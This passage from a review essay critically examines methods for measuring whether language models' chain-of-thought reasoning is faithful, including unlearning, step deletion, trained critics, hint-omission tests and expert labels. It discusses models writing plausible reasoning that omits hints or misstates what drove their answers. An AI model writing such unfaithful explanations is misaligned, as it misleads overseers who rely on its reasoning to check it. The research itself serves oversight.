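where reliability is the share of the variation that reflects what the researchers want to measure. If both reliabilities were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of 0.30. The scores are probably noisy as well as the ratings, since some of each score reflects the general disturbance from unlearning instead of the step's content.

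But only severe noise could hide close agreement. For a true correlation of 0.7 to appear as 0.15, the human ratings and the FUR scores would both need a reliability of about 0.21. Single ratings from trained students on school science and general knowledge are probably more reliable than that. The FUR scores could be that unreliable, but that would be a problem with FUR rather than with the readers.

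Adding raters would raise the observed correlation only slightly. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of five has a reliability of about 0.83, which would raise an observed correlation of 0.15 to about 0.19. The main benefit would be measuring how much the raters agree, because a score can't be expected to match human judgement closely on steps where people disagree.

The volunteers' shared background is a smaller limitation. People who work on language models may be more suspicious than most users of a fluent but empty step, or better at following the argument. Either difference could change the ratings, but it isn't clear whether the correlation would rise or fall.

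### What "supports" asks for

The volunteers judged whether the highlighted step supports the predicted answer in the context of the chain. Most people would take this to mean whether the step is a reason for the answer, whereas FF-soft concerns causes inside the model. Guessing what had influenced the model would be a different task, and people may not be good at it.

Raters could disagree about whether a step supports the answer even if they treat this as a question about reasons. The third step of the compact disc example restates the answer, so it is as hard to rate as step 3 of the refraction chain. The first step gives Washington's dates, which prove nothing without the date of the compact disc in the second step. The second step also says how long after Washington's death compact discs appeared, so a strict reader might consider the first step unnecessary.

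The context also differs, because readers judged each step alongside the rest of the chain, whereas FUR measures the direct answer. The model might answer "no" simply because it associates Washington with the eighteenth century and compact discs with modern technology. The exact dates would then be good reasons for a reader but have little effect on the direct answer.

Readers would also find it hard to give ratings that match some of the scores. In the chain from Tutek and colleagues where unlearning a background sentence raised the probability of the model's answer, unlearning two others lowered it. A reader who looks for relevant facts has little reason to rate the three so differently.

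Wrong answers also complicate the ratings. Across the two models and datasets, direct answers were correct about 71% of the time on average. If the sample was similar, nearly 30 of the 100 steps came from chains with a wrong answer. A false statement can support a wrong answer, but a volunteer who notices the mistake may hesitate to call the statement supportive. Comparing the correlations for right and wrong answers would show whether this affected the results.

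A clearer study would ask several people separately whether a step is true, whether it would be a good reason if it were true, and whether it adds anything beyond restating the answer. It would also compare steps from the same chain, since they all share the same original probability. If a question's answer is easy to disturb, all its steps can get large scores. Readers can't see this, so comparing steps across questions would count it as disagreement between the scores and the human ratings.

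### Faithfulness and plausibility again

Tutek and colleagues regard the correlation of 0.15 as further evidence that faithfulness in general doesn't correlate with plausibility. They cite *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* by Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), which argues that language models are good at writing explanations that seem logical to people, but that these need not reflect how the models reached their answers.

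Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju warn that a plausible explanation may be unfaithful, which would be true even if plausibility and faithfulness were fairly highly correlated. The claim that the two do not correlate in general is much stronger, and 100 steps with an interval reaching 0.34 can't establish it. The study also used only one measure of faithfulness, two related models and a sample without neutral steps.

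The result does support the narrower warning, if FF-soft is a reasonable measure of what the model used. If it isn't, the low correlation is uninformative, because random scores would also fail to match the ratings. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can't validate a faithfulness measure, and by the same argument the low correlation doesn't show that FUR is wrong.

Tutek and colleagues also conclude that the steps FUR identifies as important are not plausible to people. That conclusion depends on how high the ratings were, which a correlation doesn't measure. If readers had given nearly every step a 4 or a 5 regardless of its score, the correlation would have been close to zero even though they found the important steps convincing. The average rating of the 60 high-scoring steps would show whether people found them plausible, but the published paper doesn't report it.

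Tutek and colleagues suggest that closing the gap between faithfulness and plausibility may require training models specifically for plausible reasoning. But Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju worry that making explanations more plausible may make them less faithful. Their worry seems well founded if the training rewards only human approval, because a model could learn to write steps that people rate highly whether or not its answer depends on them. Ratings would then rise for every kind of step, and their correlation with FF-soft could stay the same or fall.

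## Whether readers can identify the steps a model uses

Researchers can check readers' guesses about which steps influenced the model by changing those steps and running the model again. No experiment on the model can disprove a reader's rating of how well a step supports the answer, because the rating doesn't describe what the model did.

### Picking the influential step

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) uses a test of this kind, built from 30 reasoning chains. DeepSeek-R1 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model each wrote chains for the same 15 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, all of which both models can solve.

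The researchers choose a target sentence in the chain and delete one earlier sentence. They keep the rest of the text before the target and have the model write the next sentence again. If q is the question, c is the deleted step and t is the target, then

c influences t if M(q, steps before t, without c) differs in meaning from t

where M is the first sentence the model writes. The model runs at temperature 0, which means it always picks the most probable next token, so only the deletion can change the result. The researchers never delete the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply write it again.

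A second language model rates how similar the old and new sentences are on a scale from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less counts as a change and 8 or more as no change, and the researchers discard everything in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

Each test question shows a problem and the chain up to the target, and marks four earlier steps, exactly one of which influences the target. As a hint, readers also see the opening words of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion. Eighty people with university degrees and English as their first language answered 50 questions each, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

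Readers chose the right step 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Familiarity with AI reasoning, a technical education and time spent on a question made no significant difference to accuracy. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains and 20.9% on Qwen-3's.

Readers scored below chance on Qwen-3's chains, so the wrong options must have attracted them more than the right one did. Their scores on the DeepSeek-R1 questions had a standard deviation of 16.6 points, compared with about 9 expected from pure guessing on about 24 questions, so some readers were probably using a strategy that worked on those chains. Levy and colleagues describe the failure as universal, which seems too strong for DeepSeek-R1.

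The small number of questions matters more than the number of readers. If accuracy varied by about 20 points between questions, the average over 50 questions would have a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the overall 29% would not be clearly above chance for new questions of the same kind. The tests comparing the two models account for variation between readers but not between questions, so the difference between the models is less certain than its p-value of under 0.001 suggests.

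Agreement among readers didn't help much. On 25 questions, at least half the readers chose the same option. The body of the paper gives the accuracy of these majority choices as 40%, which matches 10 correct answers out of 25. The abstract gives 42%, which doesn't match any whole number out of 25. Guessing would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that a group does better than chance.

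### What the deletion test counts as influence

Some of the correct answers are surprising. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option states the length of the sprints, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

The step that contains the length is the best reason for the target, but deleting it has no effect because the model can still see the same length in the problem. This is another case of overdetermination, so readers can be marked wrong for following the argument correctly.

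The table shows four of the questions on which most readers agreed.

| Target step | Most common choice | Step that changed the target | What the model wrote instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, is that right?" | The discounted price is $3 | "Okay, let's see." | "Therefore, the total cost should be..." |
| Asks whether a download loses its progress | The computer restarts | "First, let me break down the problem into parts." | "Let me break it down step by step." |
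| Charleston has 4 × 20 sheep | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle | "Seattle has 20 sheep." | A plan to find Charleston's total first |
| "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." | "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | The same step | "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25..." |

In the first row, the model had already worked out the total of $64 before it reached the target. Deleting "Okay, let's see." made it state a conclusion instead of questioning its result, but may not have changed the answer. Levy and colleagues measured influence on a later sentence, so their results don't show whether readers can identify the steps that contributed to the answer. It would have been hard to build a test of influence on the answer from these problems, because false steps in GSM8K chains rarely change the answer, as Jia and Mu found.

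In the second row, the model seems to have written the deleted sentence again, and it may then have produced the original question one sentence later. Levy and colleagues exclude the step just before the target for this reason, but the same thing can happen when they delete an earlier step. In at least two more of the eight questions in their appendix, the new sentence also begins by restating the deleted one. The test counts this as influence on the target, although the deletion may only have delayed the target sentence.

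Most readers got the question in the last row right, but the model's new sentence starts the same calculation in a different form. Influence in this test can therefore mean a change of method or wording that leaves the reasoning intact.

Running the model at temperature 0 can also turn a tiny effect into a complete one. Suppose the model has a 51% chance of writing the target when a filler sentence is present and a 49% chance when it is absent, and otherwise writes a single alternative. Resampling would give the filler a contribution of 0.02. At temperature 0, the model would always write the target with the filler and never without it, which no reader could be expected to predict.

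Discarding the mid-range similarity ratings should have made the test easier by removing cases where the target changed only slightly. But it doesn't remove near-ties in probability, because two sentences with nothing in common can be almost equally probable.

The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting how a chain will change when a sentence is removed, which is a good reason not to assume the text shows what caused each step. It is weaker evidence that readers misunderstand how the model reached its answer. To test that, researchers would need to ask readers how removing a sentence affects the answer, measure that effect by resampling, and use problems hard enough for individual steps to matter.

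### Language models as readers

In September 2026, Du and colleagues tested whether language models could estimate how much a reasoning step affects a model's answer. They measured this effect as self-advantage, the change in the probability of the model's original answer when it adds the step. Four Qwen models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters acted as judges. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and estimated that step's self-advantage on a scale from −1 to 1.

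Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test were consequential, meaning that they had a large, sudden and lasting effect on the chance of the answer. A judge that called every step unimportant would be right 98.2% of the time, so accuracy would be a useless measure. Du and colleagues instead rank the steps by the size of their predicted effect and calculate

precision = consequential steps flagged / all steps flagged

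recall = consequential steps flagged / all consequential steps

Suppose a set of 1,000 steps contains 18 consequential ones, and 6 of them are among the 10 steps a judge ranks highest. If we flag those 10, precision is 60% and recall is 33%. Flagging more steps raises recall but usually lowers precision. The precision-recall area averages precision over all levels of recall. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.018 for a random one.

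Even a reader who knew the true advantages wouldn't score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and contain errors. To estimate the best achievable score, Du and colleagues again split the rollouts in half, rank the steps using one half, and score that ranking against labels from the other. This gives a noise ceiling of about 0.6, the score that a second, equally noisy measurement of the same steps would get.

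The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, one ninth of the ceiling. On AMC 23, a set of competition problems outside the main test, it scored 0.080, one sixth of the ceiling for that set. The smallest judge was barely better than chance. Larger judges did better but still scored far below the ceiling.

The form of the question also mattered. In a second version, judges estimated the probability of the final answer before and after each step, and the researchers subtracted one estimate from the other. Judges of every size scored close to chance. An error of a few points in each estimate would probably hide most of the real differences.

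Du and colleagues also trained critics, which are versions of the same four models that learned from measured rollouts. They used four-fifths of the data from five sets of mathematics problems for training and the rest for testing.

| Reader | Responses | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Best untrained judge | All | 0.065 |
| Trained critics | Incorrect | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Trained critics | Correct | 0.065 to 0.10 |
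| Noise ceiling | Either | Roughly 0.5 to 0.6 |

The critics did best when they had to pick out only a few steps. Among the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest in incorrect responses, the stronger critics were right 55% to 60% of the time, close to the ceiling of about 61%. In correct responses, they were right only 8% to 16% of the time, against a ceiling of 72%. A critic could therefore help someone choose a few steps to inspect in an incorrect response, but most of the steps it picked in a correct response would be false alarms.

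The gap between correct and incorrect responses also appeared when the chains came from the larger Qwen3-8B. Critics trained on a model with thinking mode on also scored above chance, but even further below their ceiling.

### Why wrong answers are easier to read

Du and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may be spurious. The consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the answer, so a critic could score well by learning to recognise such steps without analysing the reasoning. They also suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the insight that leads to a correct solution.

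Another of their results makes the explanation based on announcements more plausible. When they repeated the experiment with the other form of advantage, a step's effect on the probability of the correct answer, the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones, relative to chance. For an incorrect response, the critics' task in this version is to find where the correct answer became less likely, rather than where the model settled on its wrong answer.

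The critics seem to be good at finding where a wrong answer appears, which the wording often reveals, but much worse at finding the step that caused the error. Rescoring them without the steps that state an answer would test this directly. Finding the cause would be more helpful to people trying to understand an error, because they can find the stated answer themselves.

The low scores on correct responses don't prove that the text lacks the information. The largest critic did about as well as the smallest, which could mean that the critics had all extracted what the text contains, or that they needed more or better training data. The judges' and critics' results suggest that the task is hard even for a practiced reader, but they are not people, and a direct comparison would require people to rate the same steps.

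### Steps that people confirm as failures

Readers can also check steps that software has already picked out. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a tool that looks for reasoning failures. ARBOR records what each step in a chain establishes and compares new steps with that record. It flags a step that, for example, repeats an earlier result, abandons an approach that could still work, or draws a conclusion the established results don't allow.

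They ran the method on reasoning chains that Qwen3-8B wrote for logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and planning problems. Four language-processing researchers then read 422 cards, each showing a flagged step and the text around it, and decided whether the step was an example of the stated failure. Simpler methods, such as searching for similar wording or for words like "alternatively", had flagged some of the steps.

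| Failure | Confirmed, flagged by ARBOR | Confirmed, best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an earlier result | 64% | 62% |
| Abandoning a workable approach | 32% | 27% |
| Continuing to search after a correct answer | 77% | 11% |
| Unsupported deduction | 78% | 11% |

Overall, the annotators confirmed 110 of the 176 ARBOR cards they could decide, or 63%. Only one person read each card, so an unconfirmed card could reflect a mistake by ARBOR or an unusual reader. The single support ratings that Tutek and colleagues collected have the same limitation. Confirmation can also depend on how a failure is defined. In a follow-up, one annotator called a restatement a repetition in 16 of 25 cases when the model restated its own result, but in only 5 of 20 when it restated the puzzle.

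Abandoned approaches had the lowest rate, partly because the chain rarely shows whether the old approach could still have succeeded, which a reader has to know to call the switch a mistake. The annotators could not decide on 11 of these cards. Li and colleagues then showed them ARBOR's record of the approach and its verdict on whether it was still workable. The annotators settled 9 of the 11 and agreed with the verdict on 7 of those 9. They had seen the verdict first, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it, but the result suggests that they had been undecided because they lacked information.

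These rates concern reasoning failures, not contributions to the answer, and a reader can correctly identify a repetition that had no effect on the outcome. Chains in which the model derived an earlier result again were no more likely to end in a wrong answer than other chains of the same length on the same task (odds ratio 0.98). The odds of a wrong answer were about ten times higher for chains in which the model committed to an answer that its own results or the task contradicted.

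People's impressions of a text can mislead them even when they are looking for errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong planted errors in correct solutions and showed the solutions to 50 people in different formats. Participants preferred solutions laid out as plans or subproblems, but found errors more easily in plain chains of thought. In another user study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), reasoning traces made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct.

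### What the text reveals about a step's contribution

A step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the reader can't see. In the base-16 problem from *Thought Anchors*, the model planned to convert the number to decimal. If it had always made that plan, the step would have had no advantage, even though the text would have been identical. Readers who know the model well might guess how likely the alternatives were, but they can't tell from the step itself.

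Readers can agree closely about how the steps of an argument fit together. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) labelled the links between steps in 31 reasoning chains, such as where one step follows from another or checks it. Two annotators labelled each chain separately, and their agreement on the links was 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators had co-written the paper and knew the labelling scheme well, so other readers would probably agree less.

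These links don't match measured influence very well. Lee and colleagues applied attention suppression, the *Thought Anchors* test that blocks a model from attending to one sentence, to QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model. The scores predicted the labelled links better than chance, but not significantly better than assuming that each step is linked to the ones just before it. The mismatch isn't entirely due to readers' mistakes, because language models labelled most of the chains in this larger comparison and the suppression test has its own weaknesses. But close agreement about an argument's structure doesn't establish which steps influenced the model.

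In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) compared a judge that reads the text with probes of the models' activations. They used correct solutions to mathematics problems that the models usually could not solve without a reasoning chain. They removed steps one at a time as long as the model could still reach the right answer and the remaining text stayed reasonably natural. They counted the steps that remained as important.

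Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge that read only the text, distinguished important steps from removable ones at most 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Probes were correct at least 80% of the time. The judge's rankings were also a poor guide to which steps could be removed. For all five models and both sets of problems, removing steps in the judge's order left a longer chain than removing them in random order. This may be because the judge ranks connecting phrases low, but the requirement for natural text makes them hard to remove.

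This comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples and Gemini was given none. The procedure that produced the labels also used the model's internal signals to choose which steps to remove, though Nikankin and colleagues ran a control with other labels.

They conclude that the text alone is probably not enough, but one of their results suggests otherwise. They gave one model's chain to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. This probe predicted the first model's important steps about as well as a probe on the first model did, although the second model had seen only the question and the text. Much of the information must therefore be recoverable from the text, even though Gemini did not recover it when asked. The critics that Du and colleagues trained may also have missed information in the text. However, removability and advantage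 are different measures, and a step that is easy to identify by one may not be easy to identify by the other.

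## Checking the measures against each other and against known cases

Researchers have no record of a model's true reasons, but they can at least check how far their metrics agree, as Sun and colleagues do. Agreement is weak validation, because two metrics can share a flaw. If a model is almost undecided on a question, a text edit and a round of unlearning may both change its answer, and both metrics would then score a step as important when it did not matter.

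A better check requires cases where researchers already know something about the reasoning. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two sources of such cases: chains that experts have labelled, and tasks where the model's output shows which intermediate computations must have occurred. Researchers can also create cases by planting the reason for an answer in the model.

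### Planting the reason

In one example from *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

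Another task is to count how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it is still two after an edit that reclassifies countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture. The remaining tasks are analogies about cities and countries, and questions that need several facts.

A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score:

diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

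In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by stating the new fact in the prompt, and they supplied the explanations instead of having the models write them. They tested a Qwen and a Gemma model on the four tasks, giving eight results per metric.

| Metric | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
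| Filler | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Truncation | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Word insertion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer. Word insertion adds a random word to the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word.

Zaman and Srivastava compare these scores with 0.5, the result of guessing. No metric was significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, scoring above 0.5 in all eight results, but the difference was significant in only five. On the questions that need several facts, no metric did significantly better than guessing, although that task had only 200 examples.

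The scores near zero make simulatability and word insertion look worse than they are. Both give coarse results, so the two explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. A yes-or-no metric that tossed a fair coin for each explanation would score the faithful one higher in only a quarter of pairs, so its baseline should be 0.25 rather than 0.5. When Zaman and Srivastava made the filler test yes-or-no, its result for Qwen on fact checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008. They conclude that graded metrics are better. Graded scores do carry more information, but counting each tie as half a success would separate metrics that cannot tell the explanations apart from those that score the unfaithful one higher.

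The method also depends on the edit having worked. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to the edited model than the other one. It nearly always was on fact checking, but less than half the time on the analogies, probably because the models had already learned the capitals too well. CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 comes from the analogies, so it may not mean much.

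They repeated the test on Qwen with MEMIT, which writes the new fact into the weights. They report that the metrics' fact-checking scores correlated at 0.91 between the two editing methods, and conclude that the choice of method makes little difference. But this correlation comes almost entirely from simulatability and word insertion, which score near zero with both methods. Among the other six scores in the published tables, the correlation is about −0.4. With MEMIT, the filler test's score fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and truncation's from 0.75 to 0.48. A metric that works when the reason is in the prompt may therefore fail when the reason is in the weights.

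This matters for FUR, which is meant to test knowledge in the weights and was not among the metrics. A suitable test would first use MEMIT to make the model treat Rihanna as a researcher. Unlearning the sentence that calls her a researcher should then lower the probability of "no" more than unlearning one that calls her a lawyer.

Researchers can also control what a model learns from the start. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes small transformers trained on arithmetic with varying amounts of noise in the reasoning. Once the noise passed a threshold, the models' written reasoning became less consistent, and editing it had almost no effect on the answers. Two quite different measures detected the same change, though in models far simpler than the ones people use.

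### Chains that leave out a hint

In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava checked a common test for unfaithful reasoning. Researchers add a hint to a question, keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and call the chain of thought unfaithful if it does not mention the hint. The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. Among three small models, roughly 80% or more of the chains failed the test in every setting.

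Zaman and Srivastava then ran two more tests on the failing chains. In the filler test, they replaced each chain with three dots and checked whether the model abandoned the hinted answer. The second test was FUR. The table combines their counts for three question sets and all three hints.

| Model | Chains omitting the hint | Faithful by filler test | Faithful by FUR | FUR, share of all chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
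| Gemma-3-4B | 4,570 | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) | 18% |
| LLaMA-3B | 745 | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) | 41% |
| LLaMA-8B | 2,503 | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) | 4% |

Overall, the filler test disagreed with the original verdict on 28% of the chains it could be used on, and FUR on 33%. The rates varied widely. For example, FUR found a faithful step in none of 83 Gemma chains in one setting and in 33 of 34 LLaMA-3B chains in another. The FUR figures are probably too high, because the study had no control with irrelevant sentences.

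These tests can disagree without contradicting each other because they measure different things. Suppose a chain never mentions the professor but gives a bad scientific argument for the professor's answer, and the model needs that argument to choose it. The chain omits one cause of the answer but includes another. Zaman and Srivastava call such a chain incomplete rather than unfaithful.

They also separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the chain:

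direct effect = p(hinted answer | hint, original chain) − p(hinted answer | no hint, original chain)

indirect effect = p(hinted answer | no hint, hinted chain) − p(hinted answer | no hint, original chain)

The hinted chain is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on every question set, even though the chains did not mention the professor. The indirect effect seems better evidence than the counts in the table, because it measures how far the chain itself moves the model towards the hinted answer. Macar and colleagues found something similar when they moved hinted reasoning into prompts without the hint.

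Zaman and Srivastava also make a weaker argument, based on sampling 128 chains per question and estimating the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For Gemma with the professor's hint, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 chains, and they take the increase as a sign that single chains are incomplete. But if each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time. The chance barely rose for the metadata and black-square hints, which they see as evidence that the increase isn't just luck from drawing more chains, but a very low mention rate per chain would also keep it nearly flat.

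The original verdicts are also uncertain, because a language model decided whether each chain acknowledged the hint. On 100 chains that the researchers labelled by hand, the model's precision was 36% and its recall 31%, which implies that it found only 5 of 16 acknowledgements. When they repeated the filler test and FUR on chains containing no words from the hint, the overall pattern held.

### Three judges, the same chains

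Comparing several judges on the same text shows more clearly how much the choice of judge matters. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 cases in which twelve open models switched to a hinted answer. The first searched for 38 patterns of words. The second added a panel of three language models for cases the search missed. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

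The classifiers called 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the chains faithful, respectively. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude 53.9%. Young measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For these hints, agreement was barely better than chance (κ = 0.06). The panel method classified 883 chains as faithful that Claude did not, while the reverse was true for only 2. A chain can mention the professor's view without using it as a reason, and the two classifiers handle such chains differently.

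The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel method and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Both rankings used the same chains, so neither the models nor the questions can explain the difference.

### Expert labels

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label reasoning chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The questions covered logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. The experts first worked separately, then discussed their disagreements, checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they could not settle. Their final agreement was high (κ between 0.81 and 0.97), but because it was measured after discussion, it does not show how often two independent readers would agree.

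The finished dataset has 1,183 chains, 389 of them labelled unfaithful. The labels do not simply match whether the final answer was correct, since 185 unfaithful chains reached the right answer and 189 faithful ones reached a wrong answer.

Shen and colleagues tested how well eleven detectors found the unfaithful chains, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the range and average over the 16 combinations of model and question set, with scores out of 100.

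| Detector | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging the whole chain | 42 | 79 | 62 |
| Language model judging each step | 37 | 72 | 55 |
| Inserted mistakes | 15 | 67 | 45 |
| Truncation | 11 | 63 | 41 |
| Paraphrasing | 20 | 52 | 40 |
| Removed steps | 13 | 67 | 36 |
| Random guessing | 10 | 47 | 32 |

Flagging every chain in the dataset would give an F1 of about 50, so the text-editing tests are not useful detectors by this standard. Truncation agreed with the experts less often than expected by chance in 7 of the 16 combinations.

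But the experts had only the question, the chain and the answer, so their labels describe how the reasoning reads. In one example, the model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It said that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concluded that it did not stand for any phrase. The experts marked this chain unfaithful because, they said, it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. The conclusion seems to follow from that reasoning, and the text doesn't show how the model chose its answer anyway.

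The labels also favour the language-model judges. The instructions for the judge of whole chains describe the same two kinds of unfaithfulness the experts looked for, so its higher score mainly shows that it can apply their criteria. Text-editing tests measure something else, so a low score does not prove them wrong. Shen and colleagues leave to future work whether the visible signs match the model's actual decision process. FUR was not among the detectors.

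They also argue that stronger models are harder to check because their explanations are more deceptive. On the algebra questions, the judge that evaluated whole chains had an F1 score of 73 for Qwen2.5-7B, 55 for GPT-4o-mini and 42 for Gemini. The F1 score for random guessing also fell, from 41 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for Gemini. F1 drops when unfaithful chains are rarer, even if the judge is just as good at recognising them, so the lower scores are weak evidence that the stronger models' explanations are more deceptive.

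### Which questions count

Even two valid metrics can give different percentages because they cover different questions. Most studies apply an eligibility filter before calculating anything.

| Study | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tutek and colleagues (FUR) | Questions with the same answer directly and after a chain | Questions where the chain changed the answer |
| Scalena and colleagues | Questions where a chain clearly helped | Questions the model already got right without one |
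| Bogdan and colleagues | Problems the model solved 25% to 75% of the time | Easy problems and nearly hopeless ones |
| Ye and colleagues | Chains with correct answers | Chains that led to a wrong answer |
| Jia and Mu | Questions answered correctly in at least three steps | Wrong answers and very short chains |
| Du and colleagues (thinking model) | Responses of up to 600 steps, 81% of the total | The longest responses |
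| Young | Cases where the model switched to the hinted answer | Cases where the hint did not change the answer to the hinted one |

Each filter has a reason. Ye and colleagues want to separate reliance on the reasoning from failure at the task, and they also discard edited steps that differ too much from the original in length or fluency. Du and colleagues drop the longest responses to save computation. But the filters can be almost opposite, since a question that the model answers correctly with or without a chain is suitable for FUR but would be excluded by Scalena and colleagues.

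Counting only eligible questions can change the headline figure substantially. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions, 60 are eligible for FUR, and unlearning changes the answer to 24 of them. The score is 40% of eligible questions (24/60) but 24% of all questions. A suitable test of the other 40 might have found faithful chains for anywhere from none to all of them, so the overall figure could be between 24% and 64%.

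Suppose a second model has 30 eligible questions, and unlearning changes its answers to 18 of them. It scores 60% on eligible questions and 18% on all 100 questions, so it ranks above the first model on one measure and below it on the other.

The choice of which chains to count can reverse a comparison between models. In the hint study by Zaman and Srivastava, LLaMA-8B has a much higher FUR rate than Gemma among eligible chains (77% against 26%), but a much lower one among all chains that omitted the hint (4% against 18%). The most extreme case is a set of easy science questions with the metadata hint. Of the 1,123 LLaMA-8B chains that omitted the hint, only 34 were eligible, and FUR found a faithful step in 31 of those (91%). Many of the rest were empty or contained only end-of-text markers.

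The effect is smaller when most questions qualify. For LLaMA-3B on ARC-Challenge, Tutek and colleagues could use 177 of 230 questions, so the published 64% of usable questions is 50% of all questions.

Studies also count different things. FUR's chain-level score counts a chain if any of its steps changes the answer, whereas Du and colleagues report the share of individual steps that are consequential. If 2% of steps are consequential and chains have 50 steps, each chain has one consequential step on average, so a result of 2% could describe reasoning that matters in most chains. In hint studies, a high percentage may mean only that the chains mention the hint, whether or not the rest of the reasoning had any effect.

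For these reasons, a model that scores 64% on FUR does not necessarily reason more faithfully than one that scores 50% on a text-editing test, or less faithfully than one that scores 80% on a hint test. Tutek and colleagues avoided part of the problem by running FUR and the mistake test on the same questions, but the questions they chose suited FUR. A fair comparison would run both metrics on the same chains, report how many chains were collected and how many each metric could score, and include a table of where the verdicts differ. It would also need a control for each metric, such as unlearning an irrelevant sentence for FUR or paraphrasing a step for a text-editing test.
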